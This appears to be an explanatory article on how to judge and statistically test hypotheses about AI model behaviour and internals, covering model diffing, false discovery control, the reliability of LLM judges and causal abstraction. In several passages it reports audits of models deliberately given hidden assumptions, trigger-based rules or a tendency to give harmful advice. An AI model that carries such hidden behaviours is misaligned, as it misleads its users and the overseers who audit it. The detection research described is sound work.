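# Criteria for judging hypotheses that explain an AI model's behaviour

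## What is being judged, and what a formal criterion has to do

An explanatory hypothesis about an AI model is a statement about what the model does, or how it does it, that could turn out to be false. Researchers need such statements because nobody designs the inner workings of a modern AI model. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights can read them exactly, but this does little to help them understand the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox of the field that researchers can know every part of a network exactly and still not understand the network.

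Mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by studying a model's internals. In one of its main approaches, according to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers break a network into simpler parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. The descriptions are hypotheses. When a check fails, the researchers have to change either the description or the way they divided the network.

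Some things that people call explanations are not hypotheses. A heat map of the words that most influenced a reply, for example, contains no claim about how the model works that could be true or false. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, separate the hypothesis, a claim about what some part of a model does, from the evidence that the claim is accurate. On their account, a heat map can at most be evidence. The field has many hypotheses but no settled way to grade them, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics among the major challenges.

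A behavioural hypothesis concerns a model's outputs, and anyone who can send the model prompts can test it. A mechanistic hypothesis concerns the internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It has to be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and yield predictions that could fail. A behavioural hypothesis has to meet only the last condition. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other relies on a brittle shortcut, so evidence for one kind of hypothesis does not carry over to the other.

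### Two running examples

The behavioural example comes from *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026). Model diffing is the automatic search for differences between two models, here the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of a newer version. The researchers gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, a clustering program grouped similar differences, and the language model then summed up each group in a sentence. One resulting hypothesis was that the preview version uses tables more than the stable version.

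A search through 1,000 pairs of replies will find some patterns that exist in those replies only by chance. Kempf and colleagues therefore tested their hypotheses on 500 other prompts that they had kept out of the search, known as held-out data. The table hypothesis passed this test, and a direct count of table markup also supported it.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. A circuit is a subset of a network's components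 and connections that, according to some hypothesis, carries out a task.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit behind a small grammatical task, indirect object identification. After "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They hypothesised that 26 attention heads in seven classes do most of the computation for this task, in what amounts to three steps: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to make later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

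The other four classes complicate this account. Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition in a different way. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers normally contribute little to the answer, but they take over when an experimenter disables the ordinary name movers. The task is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to it partly because its answers are single words and easy to score.

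Researchers test a claim of this kind by intervening, or changing the model's internal state to see how the output changes. One intervention, ablation, switches a component off. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name appears in a certain position but removes the information about which name it is.

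Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one sentence and replaces a component's activation with one recorded on another sentence. If the other sentence has different names and the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks, the component carried information that the task needs. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which alters the signal only along chosen connections. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

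Heads and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with sparse-autoencoder features instead. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature. A researcher looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label, such as "refusal", which is another hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method is also built on the assumption that only a few of the model's concepts are active at once and that they combine by addition.

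### Five criteria, and how they come apart

Any of five properties might make one hypothesis better than another.

- Validability, a rare word for testability, is whether researchers can test a hypothesis, and how severely.
- Understandability is how well a stated audience can grasp a hypothesis and reason correctly with it.
- Communicability is how much of a hypothesis survives its passage to someone who did not form it.
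- Transferability is how far a hypothesis holds beyond the inputs, training run or model on which researchers found it.
- Comparability is whether judges can score rival hypotheses on a common scale and rank them.

The list of criteria does not include truth, which in this field is usually called faithfulness, the agreement between a hypothesis and what the model computes. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so the evidence for it comes from the tests that validability makes possible.

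A hypothesis can be easy to understand and false. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine "el" for a doctor, and concludes that the neuron detects doctors. Every sentence that resembles the training text fits this hypothesis, but the neuron may equally well detect men. If it does, the model is not inferring gender from profession, and the researcher would be wrong to accuse it of that bias. Only sentences about female doctors or about men who are not doctors can show which of the two the neuron detects.

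A statement can also be true but impossible to follow. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) describes a regression, a formula that predicts by adding up weighted inputs, with 10,000 terms and many interactions among them. The formula describes exactly what the model does, but even trained statisticians would probably learn nothing from reading it. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2021) argues that making a phenomenon more complex does not make it any less explainable. If that is right, the 10,000-term regression still has an explanation even if nobody can understand it, which is a reason to score understandability separately from faithfulness.

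A hypothesis can be true without being validable, as another of Kempf and colleagues' experiments shows. They used a version of Google's Gemma 2 model that had been further trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The hypothesis "this model assumes a female user" was true by construction. Neither of the two diffing methods found it, because the assumption hardly ever showed in replies to ordinary prompts. Someone who could only read those replies could not have tested the hypothesis properly even after thinking of it. Validability therefore depends on the tester's prompts and access as well as on the wording of the claim.

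For transferability, Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers had identified from text in chat format. It failed to generalise when the same model received ordinary web text. Failures of communicability are harder to notice. The three-step summary of the GPT-2 circuit is easy to understand and repeat, but it omits much of what Wang and colleagues proposed, including that some heads push against the right answer and others serve as backups.

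Two hypotheses may not be comparable even when both are clear and well supported. Kempf and colleagues also ran a diffing method based on sparse-autoencoder features. Where the first method had reported tables, this one reported more "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters", the symbols that draw a table in plain text. Automated raters scored the wording about tables 3.0 for abstraction on a five-point scale and the wording about characters 1.33. The raters were instructed that abstraction is not quality and that a low-scoring hypothesis may still be valuable, so the higher score does not make the first wording better.

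### Formal, objective, transparent

Merry and colleagues object that the working test for an explainable model is still "we know it when we see it", which no regulator can audit. A formal criterion replaces this test with a stated input, procedure and result, so that different judges can apply it in the same way. The written input must include the exact wording of the hypothesis, the version of the model and the data. The written procedure must be detailed enough that a second person would take the same steps. The threshold, the score at which a hypothesis passes, should be published before the results are known, since otherwise a researcher can adjust it to fit them. Several judges should also apply the criterion independently and report how often they agree.

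A formal criterion should also be objective and transparent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, the ideal of objectivity is that "particular perspectives, value judgments, community bias or personal interests" should not influence scientific claims and methods. Agreement between judges is evidence of objectivity but does not prove it, since judges can share a bias. A criterion is transparent if outsiders can see all its parts and rerun it. If a company scores its own models by a fixed but secret procedure, its criterion is formal but not transparent.

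The test of the table hypothesis is an example of a fairly formal check. For each held-out prompt, Kempf and colleagues gave a language model the hypothesis and both replies, in random order, and asked it which reply fitted better, or whether neither did. This judge did not know which version the hypothesis favoured, and written rules covered ties. They also rated how interesting each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5, using written instructions, sample ratings and an average over three language models. This procedure looks just as formal, yet they call interestingness inherently subjective, expect that human raters might disagree about it, and trust the relative rankings more than the scores. Averaging over three models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but it cannot establish what a score of 3 should mean.

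The GPT-2 task shows why even a success rate needs its procedure spelled out. Wang and colleagues report that the model scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, and that it gives the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts the model's accuracy at 79.7%. All three figures can be correct, because they may measure different things or use different sentences. A hypothesis about how the model "does the task" therefore depends on how the researchers defined doing it.

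### Audience, language and purpose

The strongest reason to doubt that such criteria can be objective is that the quality of an explanation depends on its audience and purpose. In 2021 Merry and colleagues objected that existing definitions called an explanation "understandable" without specifying to whom. Their later paper defines an explanation of a model as a representation of it in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. "Language" here includes charts and formulas as well as words. A good explanation is accurate to the model, understandable to the audience and useful for the purpose. The formula of a heart-risk model may meet all three conditions for a statistician, but the same formula, though still accurate, fails for a patient who wants to know what to change in daily life.

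This makes objectivity harder in two ways. First, two careful judges with different readers in mind can rank the same pair of hypotheses in opposite orders without either being mistaken. Second, the standard of proof can shift with the audience. Merry and colleagues count a claim as verifiable if there is a method for checking it that the intended audience accepts as adequate, so an easily satisfied audience might accept a poor method.

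Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, reply that relative does not mean arbitrary. A height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but once the comparison group is settled, whether someone is tall is a matter of fact. Similarly, once speakers have named the audience and the purpose, it is an objective question whether an explanation enables that audience to draw the inferences the purpose requires. They acknowledge an uncomfortable consequence of this view. If an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the only aim is to help relatives who believe in astrology tell a coherent story about it, true or not, then an account of the stars' positions counts as a good explanation. They answer that such a context is rare, because people nearly always want the story to be true as well.

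The difficulty is smaller for explanatory hypotheses than for explanations in general. The astrological account may comfort the relatives, but it is false as a statement about what the AI system computed, whoever the audience is. Audience and purpose mainly affect how understandable a hypothesis is and which hypothesis is more useful, so they should be declared as part of the input, along with the data and the model version. Merry and colleagues allowed that a single metric for all audiences may be impossible but held that a common approach is still viable. An engineer who wants to strip tables out of replies may prefer the hypothesis about pipes and hyphens, while a manager deciding whether to adopt the preview version will prefer the one about tables. Their preferences don't affect whether the preview version produces more tables.

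## Testing hypotheses about what a model does

A short program can count tables to test whether the preview version of Gemini produces more of them. Most behavioural hypotheses are harder to check. No simple count detects harmful advice or invented facts, and people cannot read thousands of replies for every hypothesis. Researchers therefore use another language model, called the judge, to read the replies. How severely they can test a behavioural hypothesis then depends largely on the judge and on the rule that turns its verdicts into a decision.

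### Frequency and accuracy

Each hypothesis in the model-diffing study by Kempf and colleagues names the model that shows a behaviour more. A majority decides which model that is. If at least 65% of the differences in a cluster point to the same model, the researchers keep the cluster and name that model; otherwise they discard the cluster. For each held-out prompt, they then record 1 if the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks the named model, −1 if it picks the other one, and 0 if neither reply shows the behaviour or the judge cannot separate them. Two measures follow:

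- Frequency = (number of 1s and −1s) ÷ (number of held-out prompts)
- Accuracy = (number of 1s) ÷ (number of 1s and −1s)

In the test of the table hypothesis on 500 held-out prompts, the judge saw a difference in table use in 57 pairs, a frequency of 11.4%. It picked the preview version in 55 of those pairs, an accuracy of 96.5%. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

Earlier work merged the two measures, frequency and accuracy, into one score, the share of 1s minus the share of −1s. This equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues use two imaginary hypotheses to show why the merged score is misleading. One applies to 10% of the prompts and is always right, so on 500 prompts it gets 50 verdicts of 1 and none of −1. The other applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, so it gets 275 verdicts of 1 and 225 of −1. Both score 0.1, even though the first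 identifies the model whenever it applies and the second barely helps to tell which model wrote a given reply.

The same thing happens with real hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues also studied a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 further trained on risky financial advice, which tends to make a model behave badly on other subjects too. The table below compares two hypotheses about this model with two about the Gemini preview. The combined scores are calculated from the published frequencies and accuracies.

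| Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Retrained Qwen gives much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Gemini preview uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.11 |
| Gemini preview uses clear formatting, headings and sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 |

The combined score ranks the harmful-advice hypothesis last, although a safety team would probably want to read it first. Its perfect accuracy also needs some care, because it comes from only 17 pairs (3.4% of 500 prompts). Chance alone would almost never get all 17 verdicts correct, but a hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would about one time in twenty.

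When a behaviour can be counted directly, the judge's verdicts agree fairly well with the count. Table markup appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's, a gap close to the judged frequency of 11.4%. The retrained Qwen's replies averaged 68.1 tokens, against 495.8 for the original. These checks do not show that the judge is equally good at recognising harmful advice, which is harder and is the reason for using a judge.

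Accuracy was also lower when the models were more alike. For the two specially trained models, Qwen and the Gemma model that assumes a female user, hypotheses from either diffing method averaged more than 87% accuracy. For the two Gemini versions, the averages were 63.4% with the language-model method and 72.3% with the method based on sparse-autoencoder features. Most outside testers have to compare successive releases of a commercial model, and many hypotheses about these will be true only as tendencies.

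### Interestingness and abstraction level

An accurate hypothesis can still be uninteresting. The table hypothesis received 1.0 out of 5 for interestingness, the lowest possible rating. The three rating models were instructed to assume that each hypothesis was true and to judge its practical impact, novelty and specificity, how many prompts it covered, and whether it suggested something to do next. The rating is therefore not evidence about whether a hypothesis is true, and a false hypothesis can score 5.

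The rating for abstraction level depends on how much text someone would have to examine to verify the hypothesis. A hypothesis scores 1 or 2 if this means single tokens, 3 if it means a sentence, and 4 or 5 if it means a full reply. A very low score often means that the hypothesis covers too little to be useful, as with a claim about one punctuation mark. "Model A produces better responses", by contrast, is too broad for a developer to act on. Kempf and colleagues want hypotheses to be as abstract as possible while still precise enough to test, and accept that the best level depends on the behaviour.

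In their own results, the interestingness score depends heavily on how a hypothesis is worded. The hypothesis that the retrained Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice scored 2.67. A hypothesis that it uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions scored 4.33. The second is more specific and more surprising, qualities the raters are instructed to score highly, but it is hard to believe that a safety team would learn more from it. If all three rating models favour novelty, averaging their scores will not remove that bias. The score is more useful for choosing which hypotheses to read first than for judging whether they are true.

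### Testing for chance

Readers cannot tell from frequency and accuracy whether luck could have produced a result, and lucky results become more likely as researchers test more hypotheses. If researchers test 135 false hypotheses and accept a 5% risk of error on each, they should expect about seven to pass.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure to address this problem in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They compare a model before and after an intervention, meaning a modification such as further training. They first group prompts on related subjects into contexts and collect replies from both models. They then divide the prompts in each context into two sets. All replies to one prompt go into the same set, because otherwise near-copies of a reply could appear in both. OpenAI's GPT-5 reads 20 replies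 from each model, taken from one set, and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. The other set is the held-out data.

A cheaper language model, the discriminator, tests each hypothesis. It receives the hypothesis, one held-out prompt and one reply, but not the name of the model that wrote the reply. It then rates from 0 to 100 how well the text fits the hypothesis's description of the original model. A useful hypothesis should lead to higher ratings for the original model's replies than for the modified model's.

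The Mann–Whitney test checks whether the discriminator tends to score the original model's replies higher than the other model's. Suppose it has scored 40 replies from each model. Pairing every reply from one model with every reply from the other gives 1,600 pairs. If the hypothesis is useless, the original model's reply should score higher in about 800 of them. The share of pairs in which it does score higher, counting ties as half, is the AUC (area under the curve). An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test converts the AUC into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis carried no information.

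The p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data. Under Pope and colleagues' approximation, an AUC of 0.60 gives a p-value of about 0.06 with 80 scored replies and about 0.0003 with 400. A difference that hardly anyone would notice can therefore have a very small p-value.

To allow for the number of hypotheses, Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false hypotheses among those that pass, to a chosen level q. The researcher sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with (i ÷ M) × q. The largest rank at which the p-value is no greater than its threshold marks the cut-off, and every hypothesis up to that rank passes. Here is the calculation for five hypotheses at q = 0.05:

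| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | No |

Three hypotheses survive the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, whereas four would have passed the usual limit of 0.05 without it. Under the older, stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, only the hypothesis with a p-value of 0.001 would have passed. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit applies to the average over many such studies, so it does not mean that each surviving hypothesis has a 95% chance of being true.

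Pope and colleagues report two AUCs for each hypothesis that passes. The within-context AUC comes from held-out prompts in the context that produced the hypothesis, and the cross-context AUC comes from prompts in the other contexts. A large gap between the two means the difference between the models is real but limited to the original context. Neither AUC shows whether the hypothesis would hold for a different pair of models.

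### Planted and real differences

Pope and colleagues tested whether their procedure could detect differences they had deliberately introduced. They compared one copy of the Gemini preview with another instructed to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They tested 36 personas, with four runs each. For each persona, they considered only hypotheses from the 35 contexts on other subjects. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with a within-context AUC of 0.94 and a cross-context AUC of 0.88.

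In every run, a separate judge found that at least one hypothesis matched the planted persona. Nearly all the contexts produced a hypothesis that passed, but only about 65% produced a match. The remaining hypotheses mostly described related but vaguer traits, yet their average within-context AUC was still 0.90. A hypothesis can therefore help a discriminator tell two models apart without naming the actual difference between them. Pope and colleagues accept this and treat a validated hypothesis as a statistically supported indicator of a difference, without vouching for every clause in it.

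Long hypotheses also have an advantage in this test. If a hypothesis lists several differences, the discriminator can use whichever one fits a given reply, so a false claim may go unnoticed alongside a true one. Pope and colleagues have a language model summarise the recurring themes, which makes the results easier to read, but they do not test the themes statistically. A stricter procedure would split each hypothesis into single claims and test each one, though this would mean correcting for more tests.

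They then examined three real modifications. The first was reasoning distillation, in which a Llama model had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The second was knowledge editing, in which the researchers changed ten facts in another Llama model by directly editing its weights. The third was unlearning, in which earlier researchers had trained a Llama model to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from three collections: Persona, with statements about 135 traits and opinions; BOLD, with sentence openings from Wikipedia; and TruthfulQA, with questions that invite common misconceptions. The figures below are averages over three runs.

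| Modification | Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Passed | Within-context AUC | Cross-context AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
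| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Knowledge editing gave the most surprising results. The ten edits should have changed ten facts and nothing else, and a standard yes-or-no test on the Persona statements found almost no change, with the probability of agreement shifting by about 0.015 on average. But the edited model's longer replies were noticeably different. They often turned to politics, and repeatedly mentioned Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had changed a man's place of residence at death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, so spillover from that edit is a plausible cause. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

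The AUC of 0.59 for unlearning is a small effect. The discriminator scored 400 replies per hypothesis, more than for the other two modifications, so the test could confirm weaker differences. The hypotheses that passed describe replies with blanks, vague statements and wrong facts.

### When the search itself is adaptive

Pope and colleagues fix the prompts before they start, whereas an AI agent that investigates a model usually chooses each prompt after seeing the reply to the previous one. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Google DeepMind, 2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues measured how often such agents are wrong. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find situations in which an image generator draws right-handed people disproportionately often. The researchers then retested every reported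 pattern with 100 new queries.

Five methods that relied on the agent's own judgement had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%. Asking the model about its own behaviour was the worst method on the text tasks. It produced 7.5 reported patterns per run, of which about one passed the retest.

Madras and colleagues first added a statistical filter to these methods. They used eBH, a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg whose guarantee holds under any dependence between hypotheses. The standard version's guarantee can fail when hypotheses depend on each other in complicated ways, and an agent's hypotheses often overlap. eBH replaces p-values with e-values, which are like payouts from a one-dollar bet against chance. If there is no real pattern, the expected payout is at most one dollar, so a large payout is evidence of a pattern. With K hypotheses and a target rate of α, eBH finds the largest rank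 k at which k times the k-th largest e-value is at least K ÷ α.

This protection makes it harder for a hypothesis to pass. In the worked example, one standard conversion, 0.5 ÷ √p, turns the five p-values into e-values of 15.8, 4.6, 3.5, 2.4 and 0.9. Multiplying each e-value by its rank gives at most 15.8, but passing requires at least 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100. None of the five hypotheses passes, whereas three passed under Benjamini–Hochberg. Madras and colleagues used a more powerful version of eBH and still lost 36% of the true discoveries on average, although the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target.

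The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers much of this loss. The agent picks a hypothesis, sends a batch of queries and converts the result into an e-value. If it returns to the same hypothesis later, it multiplies the new e-value by the old one. Ordinary eBH needs an upper limit on the number of hypotheses before the search starts, and a limit twice as high as necessary doubles the evidence each hypothesis needs. DISCO instead uses the number the agent actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, the standard version of DISCO hides the model's replies from the part of the agent that chooses the next hypothesis. That part sees only which broad band each hypothesis's evidence falls into. The agent also has to stop testing a hypothesis after a fixed number of rounds or once the evidence for it passes a ceiling.

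On the text tasks, DISCO found an average of 7.1 patterns that passed the retest, with an estimated false discovery rate below 1%. The best unaided agent found 4.0, and the same agent with eBH found 3.0. DISCO did less well at finding which patterns an image generator could mirror correctly. It confirmed about one pattern per run, while the unaided methods found between 1.25 and 2.25 true ones among many false ones. A team that can check every result by hand might prefer the unaided methods' longer, less reliable lists.

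### How far to trust the judge

All these statistics are calculated from a judge's verdicts, which can change when the same question is repeated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models the same pairs of replies 50 times each and asked which reply was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the judge's majority verdict, and for 28% of the questions the figure was above 20%. One judge favoured whichever reply came first, and the two judges agreed on only 76% of the questions. It took 11 votes to reproduce the 50-vote majority with 95% probability.

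These figures probably overstate the problem for hypothesis testing. Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality, used models that are now old, and asked for an overall preference, which is vaguer than a question about tables. Newer judges can come close to human consistency. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, the judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of labels, and the raters agreed with each other on 88.9%. Pope and colleagues found much the same when two of them checked 60 of their judge's decisions about planted personas. The two agreed with each other on 77% of the decisions, while one agreed with the judge on 83% and the other on 77%. A judge that matches people this well can reasonably replace them, but where people disagree on almost a quarter of the cases, the criterion needs clearer wording.

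If a judge picks the wrong model at random in 13.6% of cases, a perfectly accurate hypothesis will appear to be 86.4% accurate. Random errors like these make true hypotheses harder to confirm, but they will not favour one model as long as the judge does not know which model wrote which reply. Collecting more votes reduces random errors but not systematic ones. In one travel article, Kempf and colleagues' judge treated the phrase "especially for women" as a sign that the model assumed a female reader, but in another, nearly identical article, it treated the phrase as neutral. If a judge also associates some unrelated habit of one model with the behaviour, the hypothesis can pass for the wrong reason.

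Hiding the expected answer from the judge is a simple safeguard. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two entries refer to the same thing. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, had an overall correlation of 0.92 with the human consensus. But on matching pairs, when the prompt revealed the correct label, the three judges' correlations were only 0.23 to 0.41. Kempf and colleagues and Pope and colleagues both withhold the comparable information from their judges.

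Changing the judge can also change which hypotheses pass. When Pope and colleagues replaced their discriminator with two other models, reasoning distillation was still the easiest modification to detect and unlearning the hardest with all three. For knowledge editing, however, the average number of hypotheses that passed fell from 29.3 to 14.0 with one replacement and 16.7 with the other. Some borderline hypotheses passed with one judge but not another, so a careful report would mark the hypotheses that pass with several judges.

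### Prompts, and differences that nobody proposes

Whether a test finds a difference depends on the prompts it uses. In the unlearning tests, the Persona statements revealed no side effects, while the Wikipedia sentence openings revealed ten on average. In the planted persona tests, prompts about wanting a large following exposed 95% of the other personas, while prompts about political conservatism exposed only 41%. A finding of "no difference" therefore applies only to the prompts tested. Madras and colleagues add that even a pattern that survives their retest may not hold for prompts written in a different way.

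Small samples can also hide real differences. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested hypotheses about where a model's errors concentrate, such as on long questions. They compared each pattern with decoys made by randomly shuffling the labels, then rechecked the survivors on held-out examples. No pattern passed on two public benchmarks. They then ran the procedure on simulated samples of the same size that contained one real pattern. When the pattern raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, the procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. It confirmed the pattern about 80% of the time only when the difference was around 36 points or more. With samples this small, failing to find a pattern is weak evidence that a model's errors have none.

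False discovery control does not reveal hypotheses that nobody proposed. The only direct way to measure such omissions is to plant a difference and see whether the method finds it, as Pope and colleagues did. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a harder version of this test, with agents that write their own prompts. The team gave one copy of a model a hidden rule, for example to avoid the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks. The agents were generally better at finding the odd behaviour than at finding what triggered it. The agents also compared a model with itself, where every reported difference is false, and their rate of false reports was low.

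Neither these agents nor either of Kempf and colleagues' methods found the hidden assumption about the user's gender. The retrained Gemma model does show this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 new replies from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of either model's replies assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. A further test on 513 more suitable prompts, from a larger sample, also found no significant difference.

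The Google DeepMind team blames the retrained model, which differs from the original in many more obvious ways, such as shorter replies and less formatting. Those differences explain why an agent would report other things first, but a model with a real hidden flaw might have just as many distractions. Someone who already suspects the assumption can test for it with a few questions about clothes. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it to someone who didn't suspect it.

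## Testing hypotheses about how a model works inside

Anyone with access to a model's weights can record every activation that a prompt produces. If a model assumes that its user is a woman, the activations probably contain some trace of the assumption, even when the reply doesn't reveal it. Finding the trace isn't enough to explain the model's behaviour, because a pattern in the activations may have no effect on what the model does.

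### From observation to intervention

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate the problem. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads one layer's activations and predicts whether the model will refuse a prompt. If the probe is nearly always right, the layer contains enough information to predict refusal, but it may not cause the refusal. An earlier layer may have encoded some other property of the prompt that causes both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects.

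An intervention can separate these possibilities. If the researcher overwrites the layer's activations and the refusal rate changes, the layer influences refusal. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question, each requiring stronger evidence than the last.

| Question | What a "yes" supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations correlate with refusal? | This layer's activations predict refusal | Whether the layer computes refusal |
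| Does changing the activations change the refusal rate? | The layer influences refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the main mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked in this one run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Published claims often go further than their evidence. For example, the usual evidence for a sparse-autoencoder feature's label is that the label predicts which held-out texts will activate the feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that this correlation does not confirm that the feature has any causal role.

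Interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistical problems, describes cases in which ablating an important component has no effect because another component compensates, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 do. A null result therefore does not prove that a component is unimportant. Patching can also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, so a large effect does not prove that the model ordinarily relies on the patched component.

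### Causal abstraction

Showing that a network follows a particular algorithm takes much more evidence than showing that a component matters. Causal abstraction is a standard for judging the stronger claim. It compares the network with a short program, called the high-level model, whose variables have plain meanings. For the indirect-object task, the high-level model could have one variable for the two names in the sentence, another for the name that occurs twice, and an output equal to the other name. The hypothesis must also map parts of the network to these variables. For example, it could map the output of the S-inhibition heads to the variable for the repeated name.

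The two levels must then respond alike to matching interventions. Take the sentence "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to" and a donor sentence that is identical except that Mary gives the drink. In the high-level model, the experimenter changes the repeated name from "John" to the donor sentence's "Mary", which changes the output from "Mary" to "John". In GPT-2, the experimenter copies the S-inhibition heads' activations from the donor run into the run on the original sentence. If the hypothesis is right, GPT-2 should now favour "John" too. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. The share of trials in which the two outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

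Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the general requirement as follows:

τ(State(L, x, ω(i))) ≈ State(H, x, i)

A hypothesis about how a network works inside can be written as a simpler, high-level model. To test it, researchers run both on the same input, intervene on a variable in the high-level model, and make the corresponding intervention on the network. They then translate the network's activations into values of the high-level variables. If the hypothesis is correct, these should match the values in the high-level model after its own intervention. Most experiments compare only the outputs of the network and the high-level model.

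A strict form of causal abstraction gives each variable its own set of neurons. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and then assign variables to parts of the result. Nearly all studies use linear alignment maps, although the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

The alignment map, which relates a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, must be restricted for the test to be informative. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map may be any function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently powerful map can then identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's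 variables, so the accuracy of the match reflects what the map can do rather than what the network does.

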